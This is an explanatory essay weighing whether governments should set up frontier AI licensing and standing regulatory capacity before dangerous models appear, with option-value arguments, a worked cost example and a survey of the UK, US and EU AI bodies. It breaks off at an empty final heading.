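# Should governments build frontier AI licensing before it is needed? Regulatory readiness and the cost of idle approval regimes

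## What are licensing, registration and standing regulatory capacity?

Frontier AI licensing would require developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models ("frontier models") to get a government's permission before training or releasing one. Some safety advocates want governments to set up licensing institutions before models become dangerous, because such institutions take years to build. Critics answer that an approval regime with little to approve would mainly keep out new firms, lose public support and invite regulatory capture, in which regulated companies steer the rules to suit themselves.

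The United States has no such licensing law as of December 2026, but senators have been negotiating a bill that comes close. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. Whether a power to block models amounts to licensing depends on details that are often missing from public debate.

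### The instruments, from lightest to heaviest

Governments have several ways to regulate a developer short of a licence. The table runs from the lightest constraint to the heaviest.

| Instrument | What the developer must do | What the government can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency requirement | Publish specified information, such as a safety framework | Nothing; it can only penalise a failure to publish |
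| Registration | Tell the government that the developer or model exists and supply basic facts | Use of an unregistered model, if the law says so |
| Reporting requirement | Send specified information, such as test results or incidents, to a government body | Nothing; it can only penalise silence or false reports |
| Audit | Let an outside examiner check the model and the company's practices against a standard | Nothing directly, though a bad finding can trigger other powers |
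| Power to order corrections | Fix, restrict or withdraw a model on the regulator's order | A particular model or practice, once the regulator has found a fault |
| Approval before release | Satisfy the regulator, and wait, before deploying a model widely | Any release, by withholding consent |
| Approval before training | Satisfy the regulator before starting a training run | The creation of the model |

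The largest step in the table is from a power to order corrections to a requirement for approval before release. Under every lighter instrument, the developer may go ahead, and the government must find any problem and act on it. An approval rule makes the developer wait, so a regulator that is slow, short of staff or unsure holds up a release that would go ahead under a correction power.

Correction powers can still be severe. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gives the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which can revoke a company's registration and so effectively end public trading in its shares.

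Whether a law calls a requirement registration or licensing is a poor guide to how it works. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, distinguish the two by how much the government deliberates. Registration is close to a formality that lets officials monitor an activity and respond when something goes wrong, while a licensing body has to review an application before approving it. But they concede that the line is often blurry. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides only after weighing the costs and benefits of their use, which is effectively licensing. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires every manufacturer of medical devices to register and list its products, and also requires approval before sale for some of the riskier ones. Even a disclosure duty can work as a licence or a ban if only a few companies can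 afford to comply.

As a rough test, a scheme is registration, whatever the statute calls it, if a developer may proceed after filing its paperwork and hearing nothing back.

### What a licence is, and where one could apply

A licence is permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. An American company may not operate a commercial reactor, sell a vaccine or export certain technologies without an agency's consent. Tom Wheeler, who oversaw more than three million radio licences as chairman of the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, calls a licence "an act of exclusion" in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). He traces licensing to the 1217 revision of Magna Carta, which required a licence to transfer crown lands, and to an English statute of 1552 that licensed alehouses to control disorder. In return for a licence, the publican became responsible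 for how people behaved on the premises.

Licences differ in how much they leave to the regulator's judgement. An applicant for a vaccine licence knows broadly what to submit: data on the product and its manufacture, laboratory and clinical studies, and draft labelling. Officials decide on export licences case by case. Guha and colleagues explain why frontier models fit the vaccine pattern badly. A crash test works because it imitates real car accidents, but nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when its developer finishes it. Developers also update their models often, and an update can change what a model does, so the regulator has to decide which updates need a new approval.

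A licence could apply at more than one point in a model's life. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides that life into three stages: assembling the computing hardware, training the model on it, and deploying the model. In Smith's illustration, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres in which OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need a second to train a frontier model there and a third to offer it to customers. A legislature could also combine these requirements, for example by requiring a licence only for deployment but refusing it to any developer that had trained the model insecurely.

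Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons why waiting until deployment may be too late, even though there is a model to test by then. Someone may steal or leak the model before release. Developers already use models internally and try them out on paid testers, so the boundary between development and deployment is not sharp. A company may also never release a model, and instead use it to produce inventions that it sells.

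Approval at the development stage is less common in other fields, but experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone flies them, even for research. Such approval is difficult for AI because, before training, a regulator can examine only the developer. The conditions that Anderljung and colleagues suggest for a development licence therefore concern the company: security against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run.

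A government can also license the company rather than the activity. A 2023 bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required dominant technology platforms, including those offering generative AI, to hold a licence to operate, and their executives to certify compliance every year. Such a licence depends on the company's size, so a small firm with a dangerous model would not need one.

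### The proposal of 2023

AI licensing drew wide attention on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits. Gary Marcus, a New York University professor emeritus and a critic of current AI methods, wanted a safety review like the FDA's before any wide release, and a monitoring agency that could recall products afterwards. Christina Montgomery of IBM, the panel's one sceptic, preferred rules for particular uses of AI, enforced by existing regulators, but when Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her, she allowed that some tools might need a licence.

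Senator Mazie Hirono said at the hearing that she could not picture a licensing scheme for so vast a technology. Altman, the best-known advocate of an AI licence, replied that the scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for when they approach artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). Hirono agreed, and said that the possible harms would be major by then.

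Anderljung and colleagues made the fullest argument that July. The 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate.

- **Unexpected capabilities.** A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers train it with more computing power, but particular skills can appear suddenly (the paper notes that researchers dispute this). Users then find more after release, by giving the model tools or further training, or merely by telling it to reason step by step. No test before release can cover everything.
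- **Misuse after deployment.** Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and users keep finding ways round the refusals. The same skill often serves good and bad ends. A model that drafts a company's internal messages can draft propaganda.
- **Proliferation.** Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars at the time, while running a finished one was vastly cheaper, so far more people could misuse a model than could build it. Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model (the numbers that make up a trained model) only to researchers who applied. Within a week they were on several public websites.

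The case for acting early rests on three problems that can occur together. A developer may release a model without knowing what it can do, then discover that its safeguards have been broken, and by then be unable to recover every copy. Fining the developer afterwards would not undo the release.

The paper proposes three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing (registration, reporting, audits and whistleblower protection), and some means of making developers comply. Licensing appears only in the third, after voluntary certification and a supervisory authority with power to investigate and fine. The paper endorses licensing tentatively, saying that licences are "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where there is evidence of potential large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. For the models of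 2023, licensing might be an excessive burden. The paper also warns that premature rules could lock in a poor design, that a regulator without expertise is easier to capture, and that regulation can entrench established firms even when the regulator is expert.

The paper supports building standards and visibility immediately, and licensing when the evidence calls for it, but it does not settle when that is. It also calls it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could be dangerous enough to warrant regulation. Readers who think that assumption is enough to justify licensing will want a licensing system much sooner than those who wait for evidence about an actual model.

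AI companies disagreed about licensing. Axios reported in July 2023 that Microsoft wanted licences for "highly capable" models, while Google and IBM preferred to rely on existing agencies. Stability AI, a developer of openly available models, feared a threshold that only a handful of firms could meet. Senator Josh Hawley, who was working on a licensing framework with Senator Richard Blumenthal, told Axios he had in mind something closer to a disclosure regime, with some guardrails that a company would have to meet to get the licence. The framework the senators later published would have required a licence, registration, testing before deployment, incident reporting and audits.

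Toner and Fist, drawing on a series of expert workshops held that summer, concluded that licences for training were not ready, partly because good practice in managing the risks was immature and partly because agencies lacked the capacity. They thought a registry of frontier models was ready. The federal government took roughly that approach. According to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, an order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to notify the government before training and to share the results of safety tests. The order did not require them to wait for a response. President Trump rescinded it when he returned to office.

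### Capacity and approval are separate things

Regulatory capacity means the staff, expertise, information, secure facilities and legal authority that a government needs to regulate well. It is "standing" if the government maintains it permanently instead of assembling it in a crisis. An approval regime legally bars developers from training or releasing a covered model without permission. People who say a government should "have a regulator ready" may mean either, and a government can have one without the other.

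Wheeler wants regulatory capacity without an approval requirement. He agrees with Altman that AI needs enforceable standards and an expert agency, but he opposes the third part of Altman's plan, licensing, which he says had come to protect the licensees in broadcasting. Toner and Fist similarly describe a small body running a registry as a "seed crystal" around which more regulatory capacity could grow, and they leave open whether it ever gets the power to refuse approval.

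One example is the federal government's order of 2 June 2026, which told agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. It also told them to design a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*). Officials could therefore learn a great deal about a model but have no power under the order to hold it back.

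Congress could forbid unlicensed training without hiring a single engineer to assess applications. Smith lists what a licensing body would need: its own staff in machine learning, cybersecurity and computer engineering, money and computing power for experiments, and the ability to react fast. Without these, it would have to either approve applications it could not assess or leave them undecided. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) add in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* that licensing would first require clear eligibility criteria and testing standards.

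Clinical trial reporting shows that a legal duty can go largely unenforced. US law requires sponsors to record trial results in a federal database, with penalties that can reach thousands of dollars a day. Guha and colleagues cite a study of a sample of trials in which almost 55% were in breach, and officials had avoided punishing anyone. That looks like reluctance at least as much as a shortage of staff. Lax enforcement of a reporting duty deprives the public of information, whereas a weak regulator applying an approval rule can do harm either by approving a dangerous model or by delaying a safe one.

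### When a regime is idle

An approval regime is idle if it is in force while few or no models pose the dangers it was created for. This could happen because legislators acted years early, because they made the regime cover the wrong models, or because AI reached a plateau, a sustained period in which the best models gain little capability regardless of spending. AI is not on a plateau in December 2026, so the argument about licensing during a plateau is conditional on one occurring.

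What an idle licensing regime would look like depends on how the law defines "frontier". Toner and Fist point out that the term can mean the most advanced models of the moment or any model above some level of risk. Some model is always the most advanced, so an agency using the first definition would always have applications to review. Developers would keep paying for those reviews even if their models posed no danger. If the law covered only models above a level of risk, the agency might receive no applications, and the cost would fall mostly on taxpayers.

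Legislators often use a third kind of boundary, a compute threshold, which is a cutoff set by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 operations, which may have been more than any model trained by 2023 had used. If capabilities plateaued while companies kept spending more on training, more models would cross a fixed threshold each year and need approval, though none would be more dangerous than earlier models.

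## Why build a regulator before it is needed?

The case for setting up a regulator early is that a government needs time to learn what a new technology does, and then more time to build an organisation that can act on that knowledge. If a dangerous model could arrive before both are done, a government that waited for clear evidence would have no organisation ready to act on it.

### Too early to know, too late to change

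The British scholar David Collingridge wrote about the first delay in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can change its course easily but does not know which changes to make. Once the harms are plain, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. If power grids, communication networks and the financial system came to rely on an AI system, shutting it down could itself do enormous damage. Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies and policies that they could still correct after mistakes showed up. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

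The second delay is part of what legal scholars call the pacing problem, in which technologies change faster than legislatures and agencies can revise their rules. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make the fullest recent argument for preparing early. They think AI makes the problem worse because developers may not know what their own models can do and institutions tend to underestimate exponential growth. They note that for over a decade the International Energy Agency kept forecasting that solar power would level off, while the industry grew by about 25% a year.

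The pacing argument depends only on models being able to change substantially in less time than a government takes to pass a law and hire the staff to apply it. It does not require exponential growth to continue. Some exponential trends have stopped, though people rarely remember them, and a few embarrassing forecasts do not show that institutions underestimate every new technology.

### What waiting is worth

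Option value is the value of being able to act later, once more is known. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that it matters for irreversible environmental damage. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the corresponding theory for business investment in a 1994 book.

Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explains the idea with a wilderness that a developer wants to turn into a resort. Refusing can make sense even if hardly anyone cares about the wilderness today. The government can still allow the resort in a few decades if people remain indifferent, but if it allows the resort now, it cannot bring the wilderness back should people come to care. The argument depends on uncertainty as well as irreversibility, because a government that knew what the wilderness and the resort would be worth in every future year could compare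 the two totals and never regret its choice.

Publishing a model's weights is probably the closest equivalent in AI to building the resort, since the developer cannot recall the copies. So far, option value seems to favour caution.

But protecting the wilderness can be irreversible too. If a government makes power companies install expensive equipment to cut pollution that turns out to be nearly harmless, the companies cannot get their money back. Pindyck describes two opposing principles. Where damage is permanent, the possibility that the harm is worse than expected should drive policy, because a government that acted too weakly cannot undo the damage. Where the cost of the policy is permanent, the possibility that the harm is milder than expected should drive it, because money spent meeting an overly strict rule cannot be recovered.

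Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calculates how far uncertainty should raise the threshold for acting. In the simplest version of the model, the social cost of a pollutant moves up and down at random, and a government may at any time pay a fixed sum to end emissions for good. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, it should pay as soon as the expected benefits match that sum. If it accounts for the option to wait, it should hold off until the social cost is γ/(γ − 1) times the level the ordinary test requires, where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. With a discount rate of 4%, no underlying trend in the social cost and volatility of 20% a year, γ is 2, so the social cost must be twice that level. Waiting is better in this model even though the pollution lingers, because a month's delay adds only one more month of emissions,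 while acting commits the government to the whole cost of the policy.

That model does not include the possibility of catastrophe. In a later review, Pindyck finds that a possible catastrophe can justify earlier and stricter action, but only if its likelihood depends strongly on how much people pollute. Similarly, Winter and Bullock suggest that restricting AI developers in democracies might not lower the overall risk, because research would continue in authoritarian states.

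A bad law can be as hard to recover from as a bad investment. The economist Charles Sims lists "political inflexibility" alongside sunk costs as a reason for less strict environmental policy, and notes that the two together often outweigh the irreversibility of the damage itself. Winter and Bullock give examples from technology. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. (The final run is only part of what a model costs to develop, but it is enough to show how badly a fixed number can age.)

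Correcting such a statute would have taken another statute, and Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became federal law in 2023. They use the figure to warn against a hasty federal ban on state AI laws, but it also weakens the case for waiting, because a legislature that is slow to repeal a bad law is also slow to pass the laws it needs in an emergency.

Option value therefore favours any cheap step that makes later action faster without committing the government to it, but creates no general presumption for or against regulating early. Pindyck makes a related point about environmental policy, which is rarely now or never because a government can usually wait for new information or start with something limited.

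*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, distinguishes between deploying a system at once, running a pilot, and waiting. A firm that waits stays flexible but learns nothing about using the technology. A pilot costs money but gives the firm skills it can use when it decides later. A government that waits, by simply declining to regulate, likewise keeps every option open on paper but becomes no better at carrying any of them out.

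The study also repeats a warning from the management literature that a series of decisions is not automatically an option. The holder of an option needs a credible right to act later, a limit on what it can lose, and a real decision to make then. A government with excellent testers but no legal power to act on their findings lacks a credible right to act.

### How would a government find out?

Waiting has option value only if the government learns something in the meantime. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) models a planner who chooses how widely society adopts AI in each of two periods. Adoption brings a benefit b and, with probability μ, also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner discovers the damage early only if people use AI, and wider use makes the discovery more likely.

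If the planner can reverse adoption, adopting fully in the first period is worthwhile when

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

where δ is the weight that the planner gives to the second period. (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the plus sign follows from Gans's own payoffs.) Suppose that the damage is four times the benefit and δ is 0.9. A planner who ignored learning would adopt AI if the chance of damage were below 25%. One who values what use will reveal should accept a chance of up to 39%. If adoption is irreversible, the same planner should adopt fully only below about 15%.

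*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) reaches the more cautious conclusion that adoption should be gradual when society can learn about the risks over time. Gans traces the disagreement to one assumption in that paper, that society learns about the risks simply as time passes, as if researchers could evaluate AI in a laboratory before anyone used it.

Frontier models fall between the two. Evaluators can test a model's hacking skills before its release, but other abilities are discovered only in use. A government with good testers moves its country closer to the laboratory case, because it can discover more before release and relies less on the public to find problems. That is a fairly strong reason to build testing capacity, but it supports an approval rule only if the tests reveal dangers in models that developers would release anyway without the rule.

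### Radical optionality

Christoph Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, and Charlie Bullock is a senior research fellow there. Their strategy, which they call radical optionality, is to avoid strict rules for now while building up the government's ability to regulate well later. It rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
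2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and harms they will bring, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology with that much influence, including military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions to provide the oversight will take years, so society cannot wait until the capabilities exist.

Winter and Bullock leave the case that transformative AI is possible to a large existing literature. They support the need for oversight by arguing that although people can reasonably complain that governments overregulated nuclear power, hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. This analogy shows that some dual-use technologies need regulation, but not how much regulation AI needs or whether existing agencies could supply it.

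The case for acting now depends on the claim about lead time. If a government could assemble a competent regulator in three months, it could accept every other claim on the list and still wait.

Their recommendations include gathering information from developers, protecting whistleblowers, testing models, securing AI companies against theft and, above all, hiring technical experts. They argue that a government that neglects all this may still regulate, but late and in a panic, harming the industry without protecting the public. Bullock (2026) similarly appeals to the companies' self-interest, arguing that if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies may be glad to have a government that can regulate precisely. I don't think libertarians can easily answer this with "do nothing", since a government's restraint now is a poor guide to what it will do after a disaster.

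According to Winter and Bullock, taxpayers bear the costs of preparing, and the burden on AI companies is negligible. In their announcement of the essay, they accept that some safety measures slow innovation. Their claim covers only a class of measures that they selected for not slowing it.

Winter and Bullock reject licensing for now. They argue against a regime like the FDA's, under which companies could develop only systems they had already proved safe. They object that governments have a terrible record of predicting technology, that regulatory regimes are hard to change, and that a strict rule of "prove it safe first" ignores the harm regulation can do. These are good objections to requiring proof before development, but they have less force against a narrower rule, such as a pre-release review of a few very capable models. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that a version of the precautionary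 principle that weighs the downsides of regulating might fit with their strategy.

They also concede that their policies would "mostly be redundant" if progress stalled and it became clear that transformative systems were not on the way. A stall that might end next year would still leave the case for preparation largely intact.

### Does wasted preparation do any harm?

The strategy is radical because of how much Winter and Bullock would spend on it. In a copy of the essay dated 20 April 2026, they want "an almost unlimited amount" of public money and political effort to go into keeping options open. They argue that even if there is a 95% chance that the money for a measure is wasted, a 5% chance of improving how the most important invention in history turns out would repay it a thousand times over. Clark quotes milder wording in *Import AI 456*: "an extraordinary amount" rather than "an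 almost unlimited amount", and governments "not much concerned" about the price rather than "not at all concerned".

In the 95%/5% illustration, a measure either helps or does nothing. Suppose instead that it has a 5% chance of doing good, an 85% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of doing harm. Ignoring its monetary cost, the measure is worth having only if the good would be more than twice as large as the harm. AI's high stakes do not settle the question, because they increase both the possible good and the possible harm. If AI is the most important invention in history, distorting or delaying it could also do extraordinary harm.

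Winter and Bullock do guard against this by warning governments off counterproductive measures and disregarding price only for measures that seem likely to do net good. But most of the difficulty is then in telling which measures those are. They acknowledge risks in their own list: onerous reporting duties could harm innovation, and loosely drawn whistleblower protections could help employees take trade secrets. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who agrees with all their recommendations, doubts that the new powers would stay as mild as their designers intend, because a determined government can usually find a more forceful use for them.

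The consistency of Winter and Bullock's argument also depends on the premise that preparation costs only money. Some advocates of strict precaution argue that even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock are unpersuaded, partly because the benefits of AI might be just as unlimited. Yet their own appeal to a 5% chance of a vast gain is a similar argument. They can accept this reasoning for regulatory capacity and reject it for licensing only if building capacity has no serious costs beyond its budget.

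Even then, "almost unlimited" is too strong, because pandemic preparedness also offers a small chance of an enormous benefit, and a government cannot spend without limit on both. The illustration supports spending far more than the present value of a sure saving would justify, but it doesn't show whether the tenth billion dollars would do as much good as the first.

### The case for a live approval rule

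Some safety advocates also want to keep options open, above all the option to stop. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write for the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards human extinction as a likely result of the present course. They mainly want humanity to "preserve the option to halt" AI development. They call for governments to build what they call an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide. They say that building it would not commit anyone to using it, and that people who disagree about the risks could still support it.

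This has the same form as Winter and Bullock's argument, but the option to halt development requires far more preparation. A government needs a laboratory and staff to test models, but to halt development it needs to know where the computing hardware is and have the cooperation of other countries. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly treats a pause as something governments must prepare beforehand, with technical containment, ways of tracing chips, and regulators who have the authority to intervene.

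ControlAI, a campaign group, goes further and wants a regulator that grants and refuses permission from the start. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning the US government's AI testing institute into an independent agency under a bipartisan panel of commissioners. It would issue three kinds of licence:

- **A training licence** for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold that Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023.
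- **A compute licence** for data centres capable of more than 10^17 operations per second. A centre of exactly that size would need about three years of continuous work to reach the training threshold, so the rule would reach well below the facilities that train frontier models.
- **An application licence** for developers who build on a licensed model, with automatic approval if the new use closely resembles an approved one and adds no significant capability.

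The regulator would also enforce outright bans on some capabilities, including AI systems that improve other AI systems.

Advocates of a live rule argue that capacity alone is not enough, partly because regulators learn by making decisions. Officials who have only written reports have never had to decide how much risk is too much, or defend a refusal against a company with good lawyers. If their first real decision concerns the most dangerous model yet built, they will have had no practice at either.

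The argument that early licensing would give regulators useful experience has some merit, but it is weaker than its supporters want. Testing teams in the United States and Britain have examined models before release, sometimes jointly, without any power to block them, so governments can acquire much of the technical skill without a veto. They cannot get practice in using a veto that way. How much practice a rule in force would provide depends on whether it brings the regulator hard cases, and an idle regime by definition brings few.

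Another reason is competition, since a company that holds back a worrying model may lose customers to a rival that does not. If every developer must pass an independent audit before release, waiting no longer puts the careful company at a disadvantage, and all developers have a commercial reason to pay for research that would help them pass. Building the capacity to regulate without putting a rule into force changes none of these incentives. This seems to be the strongest argument for a live rule, because it applies even if officials are perfectly prepared.

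Advocates of mandatory audits add that the same institution would be useful if a country later decided to pause. It would already have auditors, standards and the legal power to refuse approval, and it could create a near-pause by raising the standard until no model met it. A critic could call this a danger, since a regulator could halt an industry without the legislature voting to do so.

An approval rule that takes effect before there are experts to run it would also be hard to enforce. In a June podcast, *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discussed the same risk for Europe, whose precautionary approach could leave it regulating without the expertise to enforce its rules. Bullock accepts that people confident in the benefits of strict regulation will find radical optionality too weak, but expects them to prefer it to the status quo. They probably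 should, since the regulator they want would need the same staff.

### A worked example

A rough calculation helps to separate the value of regulatory capacity from the value of a rule in force. The figures illustrate the argument and are not estimates.

Suppose a capability that calls for a binding government decision has a 2% chance (p) of appearing each year, or about 18% over ten years. Once it does, each year the government is not ready to make that decision costs society $20 billion (D). Suppose also that building a competent regulator from nothing takes three years (L) and maintaining one costs $0.3 billion a year.

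Without capacity, the expected loss is p × D × L, or 0.02 × $20 billion × 3 = $1.2 billion a year. Spending $0.3 billion to avoid that loss is worthwhile as long as p is above 0.5%.

Now suppose that the capacity exists, and that the government can switch on an approval rule in three months (s = 0.25 years). Keeping the rule in force all the time saves only those three months: p × D × s, or $0.1 billion a year. If the rule costs developers and their customers $1 billion a year, it pays only when p is above 20%, which would mean a chance of nearly 90% within ten years. (Strictly, capacity on standby also leaves those three months exposed, so it saves $1.1 billion, and its break-even point is nearer 0.55%.)

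The table adds three variations, which the paragraphs below explain.

| Policy and assumptions | Saving per year at p = 2% | Cost per year | Pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing capacity | $1.2bn | $0.3bn | 0.5% |
| Live rule added to capacity, three-month switch-on | $0.1bn | $1bn | 20% |
| Live rule added to capacity, two-year switch-on | $0.8bn | $1bn | 2.5% |
| Live rule added to capacity, some warnings missed | $1bn | $1bn | 2% |
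| Capacity and live rule together, all the loss immediate | $1.2bn | $1.3bn | 2.2% |

The case against the live rule depends heavily on a quick switch-on. Three months is plausible if a legislature has already passed the necessary power and officials only have to invoke it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July 2026 bill that would create a power of this sort, letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. If Congress had to write the law after the danger appeared, two years might be optimistic. With a two-year delay, a live rule breaks even at a p of 2.5%, close to the 2% assumed. The delay also weakens the case for capacity alone, which would save only $0.4 billion a year because the experts would spend most of the emergency waiting for authority.

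The example also assumes that someone notices the warning. Under a dormant rule, officials must recognise a dangerous capability before they can respond, whereas a live rule requires the developer to come to them. If officials on standby missed one warning in ten, each miss cost an extra $450 billion, and a live rule prevented these misses, the live rule would be worth $0.9 billion more a year, enough to break even at 2%. An advocate of capacity could reply that examiners miss things too, and that better monitoring might catch most of the same warnings for much less than $1 billion.

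The calculation also assumes that the loss builds up steadily and stops once the government acts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three conditions for a successful shutdown: people must identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Switching off the original system may not stop a process that has spread to other systems. If the whole $60 billion loss happened in the first week, a regulator that needed three months to act would save nothing, however capable it was, and only a rule already in force could help. At the assumed 2% chance, capacity and a rule in force would together cost slightly more than they saved, but a somewhat higher chance or a larger loss would reverse that.

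For people who fear extinction, it makes little sense to put a dollar figure on the loss, and almost any chance of preventing it would justify spending $1 billion a year. But the licensing rule would still have to prevent it once in force. If a licence stopped a dangerous model in one country while a developer elsewhere released a similar one, the cost would remain and most of the benefit would be lost.

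A plateau would lower p. If it cut the yearly chance from 2% to 0.5%, capacity would just about pay for itself, while a live rule would save $25 million a year at a cost of $1 billion if the government could otherwise switch licensing on in three months. Rapid progress would raise p, but the case for a live rule would still depend on how quickly the government could switch licensing on. Even odds of such a capability within ten years imply a p of about 7%. At that level, a live rule still costs more than it saves if switching on takes three months, but saves almost three times its cost if switching on takes two years.

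## How long does it take to build a capable AI regulator?

Winter and Bullock assert that recruiting experts, arranging secure testing and designing legal powers "takes years", but they do not measure how long. Their claim can be checked against the bodies that three governments have built since 2023 to examine frontier models. The British body was testing models about eight months after ministers announced it. The European body, the only one with binding powers over developers, could not use those powers until more than two years after it opened.

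| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Announced April 2023 | Announced November 2023 | Began work June 2024 |
| Annual budget | Roughly $80m | $10m, plus a $10m loan spread over two years | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | Enough money for about 28 to 43 | Most of the 40 or so people in its safety unit |
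| First model evaluation | Around the end of 2023 | 2024 | Formal power to evaluate only since August 2026 |
| Powers over developers | None | None | Demand documents and access, evaluate models, order corrections, impose fines |
| Powers enforceable from | Not applicable | Not applicable | 2 August 2026 |

### The British and American testers

The British institute began as a taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its December 2025 report drew on two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute had about 30 technical staff by May 2024, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts the number at about 90 by August 2025. The latest annual report from DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, puts it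 above 100 and says the institute has tested more than 30 models. The testing depends on agreements with developers, because Parliament has given the institute no power to demand a model or block one.

The American body opened inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency. It signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and published its first results that November, after testing a new Anthropic model jointly with its British counterpart. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary renamed it CAISI and shifted its focus to national security and foreign AI. It has since become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though the older name is more familiar.

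CAISI has struggled in 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes a director who lasted days, a successor who lasted a few months, and no permanent leader since. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in June Senator Ted Budd asked the White House about reports that someone had ordered it to stop (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). CAISI also had no statute of its own that month, though a House committee advanced a bill to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

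Estimates of the gap between the two budgets vary. ABC News puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, which gives the $80 million in the table, while Winter and Bullock say the British institute gets roughly ten times as much as CAISI. IFP, a Washington think tank, adds half of the two-year loan to reach $15 million for CAISI. It also estimates that a technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year with overheads. At that rate, CAISI could afford between 28 and 43 technical employees if it spent nothing on computing or anything else.

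### The European office

In May 2024 the European Commission said that one of its directorates, the European AI Office, would employ more than 140 people when it began work the next month (Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024)). Two years later it was still roughly that size. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the AI safety unit (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Commission's website has given a total of "more than 125", and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models.

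The office enforces the EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024. Developers of general-purpose models had to comply from August 2025, but the office could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order changes or withdrawal, and fine the developer (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers still do not need the office's consent to release a model.

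The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). That is quick, though asking a company for information is much easier than deciding that its model must come off the market.

The two years between the law and its enforcement overstate how long the office needed, because legislators chose the delay partly to give companies time to prepare. But the office does not seem to have finished preparing by the time enforcement started. The European Commission (2026) was still advertising for AI safety and compliance staff then, and applications closed five weeks later, on 8 September.

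### Hiring, and what money can do about it

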